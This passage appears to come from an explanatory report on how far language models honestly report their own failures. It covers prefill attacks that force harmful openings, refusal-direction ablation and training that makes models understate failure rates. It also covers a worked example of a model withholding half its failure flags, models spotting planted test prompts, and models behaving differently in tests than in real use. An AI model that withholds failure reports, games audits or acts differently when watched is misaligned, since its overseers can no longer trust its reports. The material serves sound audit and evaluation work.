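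The main analysis covers only prompts where the forced opening changed a safety classifier's label for the reply. The paper's headline figure is that the models claimed 27.3 per cent of these forced replies as intended, but its separate figures for the ten models average 25.3 per cent. The table lists six of those ten figures beside the rate at which each model claimed its unforced replies to the same prompts.

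| Model | Claimed its unforced reply | Claimed its forced reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.4% | 23.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1% | 28.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9% | 77.1% |

Only the difference between the columns is evidence that a model recognized its forced replies. Llama-3.3-70B answered "no" for most of its forced replies, but also for nearly as many of the others. Larger models were not consistently better, and Gemma-3-4B answered "yes" more often for forced replies than for its own. A "yes" for a forced reply is also not clearly false, since the model did write most of the reply after the opening.

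The answers depended as much on the question as on the model. When Nguyen and colleagues asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the reply, three of the Qwen models denied it almost every time, whether or not the reply had been forced. A model with a reliable record of what happened would have answered both questions consistently.

They then edited the weights of six models to remove the direction associated with refusal, as others have done to build proposal distributions. The difference between the two claim rates, which had been 74.1 points on Qwen3-14B, fell to within six points of zero on all six models. This suggests that these models disown a harmful reply largely because it looks like something they would refuse. Refusal is not the whole explanation, because edits along random directions also narrowed the difference on some models. On four of the models, removing the refusal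 direction also made the forced openings much more likely to produce harmful replies. Weakening refusal can therefore cause more failures while removing the model's reports of them.

Training the models to answer the question correctly widened the gap on every model with at least 8 billion parameters. This training didn't carry over to the question about tampering, and on most models it raised the success rate of the forced openings by up to 28.6 points. Nguyen and colleagues recommend screening replies with a separate system instead of relying on the model's own account.

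Stronger models may notice more inserted text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted replies that contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences. When asked, the model identified 9 to 35 per cent of them as not its own and raised no false alarms. Some models also went back to their usual behaviour without mentioning that the earlier reply was not theirs, so when a model doesn't report an insertion, the insertion may still have had an effect.

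### Models that understate their failures

Training could lead a model to understate its failures without anyone planning it. If training rewards replies that sound safe and reliable, it would also reward low estimates of the model's own failure rate. Models do tend to predict more flattering rates for themselves than for AI assistants in general. Someone could also deliberately train a model to understate its failures. Ma and colleagues reward stated confidence separately from the answer to make the confidence more accurate, but a developer could use the same separation to make a model understate its chance of failure.

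Understatement makes a model's stated confidence, comparisons and self-predictions unreliable, because training can change what the model writes about itself without changing its other behaviour. Token probabilities computed from the weights are much harder to falsify because the model's replies are sampled from them. If training lowers the total probability of harmful replies to a prompt almost to zero, the model will almost never produce one in response to that prompt.

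Token probabilities apply only to the context in which they were measured. A model might give a harmful reply a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a conversation that looks like a test and 0.1 in one that looks like ordinary use. Both figures would be correct, but a tester who saw only the first would badly underestimate the risk.

### Checking a model that flags its own failures

Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts, ten of which cause a model to fail, and asks the model to flag the ones it expects to fail on. The model flags eight of the ten and 5 per cent of the other 990. In a second case, it withholds four of those eight correct flags.

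| | Full reporting | Half kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 8 | 4 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Share of flagged prompts that fail | 14% | 7% |
| Failures missed | 2 | 6 |
| Failure rate among unflagged prompts | 0.21% | 0.63% |

Prompts chosen at random would fail 1 per cent of the time, so even the second model seems very useful. A tester who examines only the flagged prompts sees 7 per cent of them fail, but cannot tell that the rate should have been 14 per cent or that six of the ten failures are among the unflagged prompts.

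The most direct check is to test a random sample of the unflagged prompts. This doesn't require knowing why the model missed a failure, so it also catches unintentional miscalibration and confident errors. But it takes a large sample. Testing 100 unflagged prompts would find at least one failure about 20 per cent of the time in the first case and 49 per cent in the second, which is hardly enough to tell the two cases apart. With 100,000 prompts and the same rates, testing 2,000 unflagged ones would find about four failures in the first case and 13 in the second. A judge that mistakes 1 per cent of harmless replies for failures would add about 20 false alarms in either case, so people have to confirm the failures it reports.

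A tester who plants known failures needs far fewer tests. The tester mixes in prompts already known to make the model fail and counts how many of them the model flags. Out of 20 such prompts, a model that reports in full would flag 16 on average, and one that withholds half of its reports would flag eight. If the tester requires at least 13 flags, the first model would fail about 3 per cent of the time and the second would pass about 2 per cent of the time.

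This works only if the planted failures resemble the ones the model might hide. A model could report every planted harmful request and still omit its false medical advice. It might also recognise planted material, as Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes recognised inserted replies. Real users' prompts that have caused failures before are probably better than prompts written for the test.

A tester can also compare a model's reported probabilities with how often the outcomes occur in samples. If the model predicts a 1 per cent failure rate on a prompt, the tester can draw 100 replies and count the failures. Four or more would appear about 99 per cent of the time if the true rate were 10 per cent, but only about 2 per cent of the time if the prediction were right. The same comparison can expose altered log-probabilities. If an interface reports a probability of 0.30 for a token, 1,000 samples at matching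 settings should give a frequency within about three percentage points of it, so an alteration of five points would usually be detectable. Ordinary sampling doesn't help with a reported probability of one in a million, so the tester needs the weights and a method such as importance sampling.

Sampling in a test can't expose a model that behaves differently in use, because the reported probabilities and the sampled frequencies may agree but both be lower than the rates in use. The tester should therefore take some of the audited prompts from real conversations and run them with the same tools, system prompt and reasoning setting that users get.
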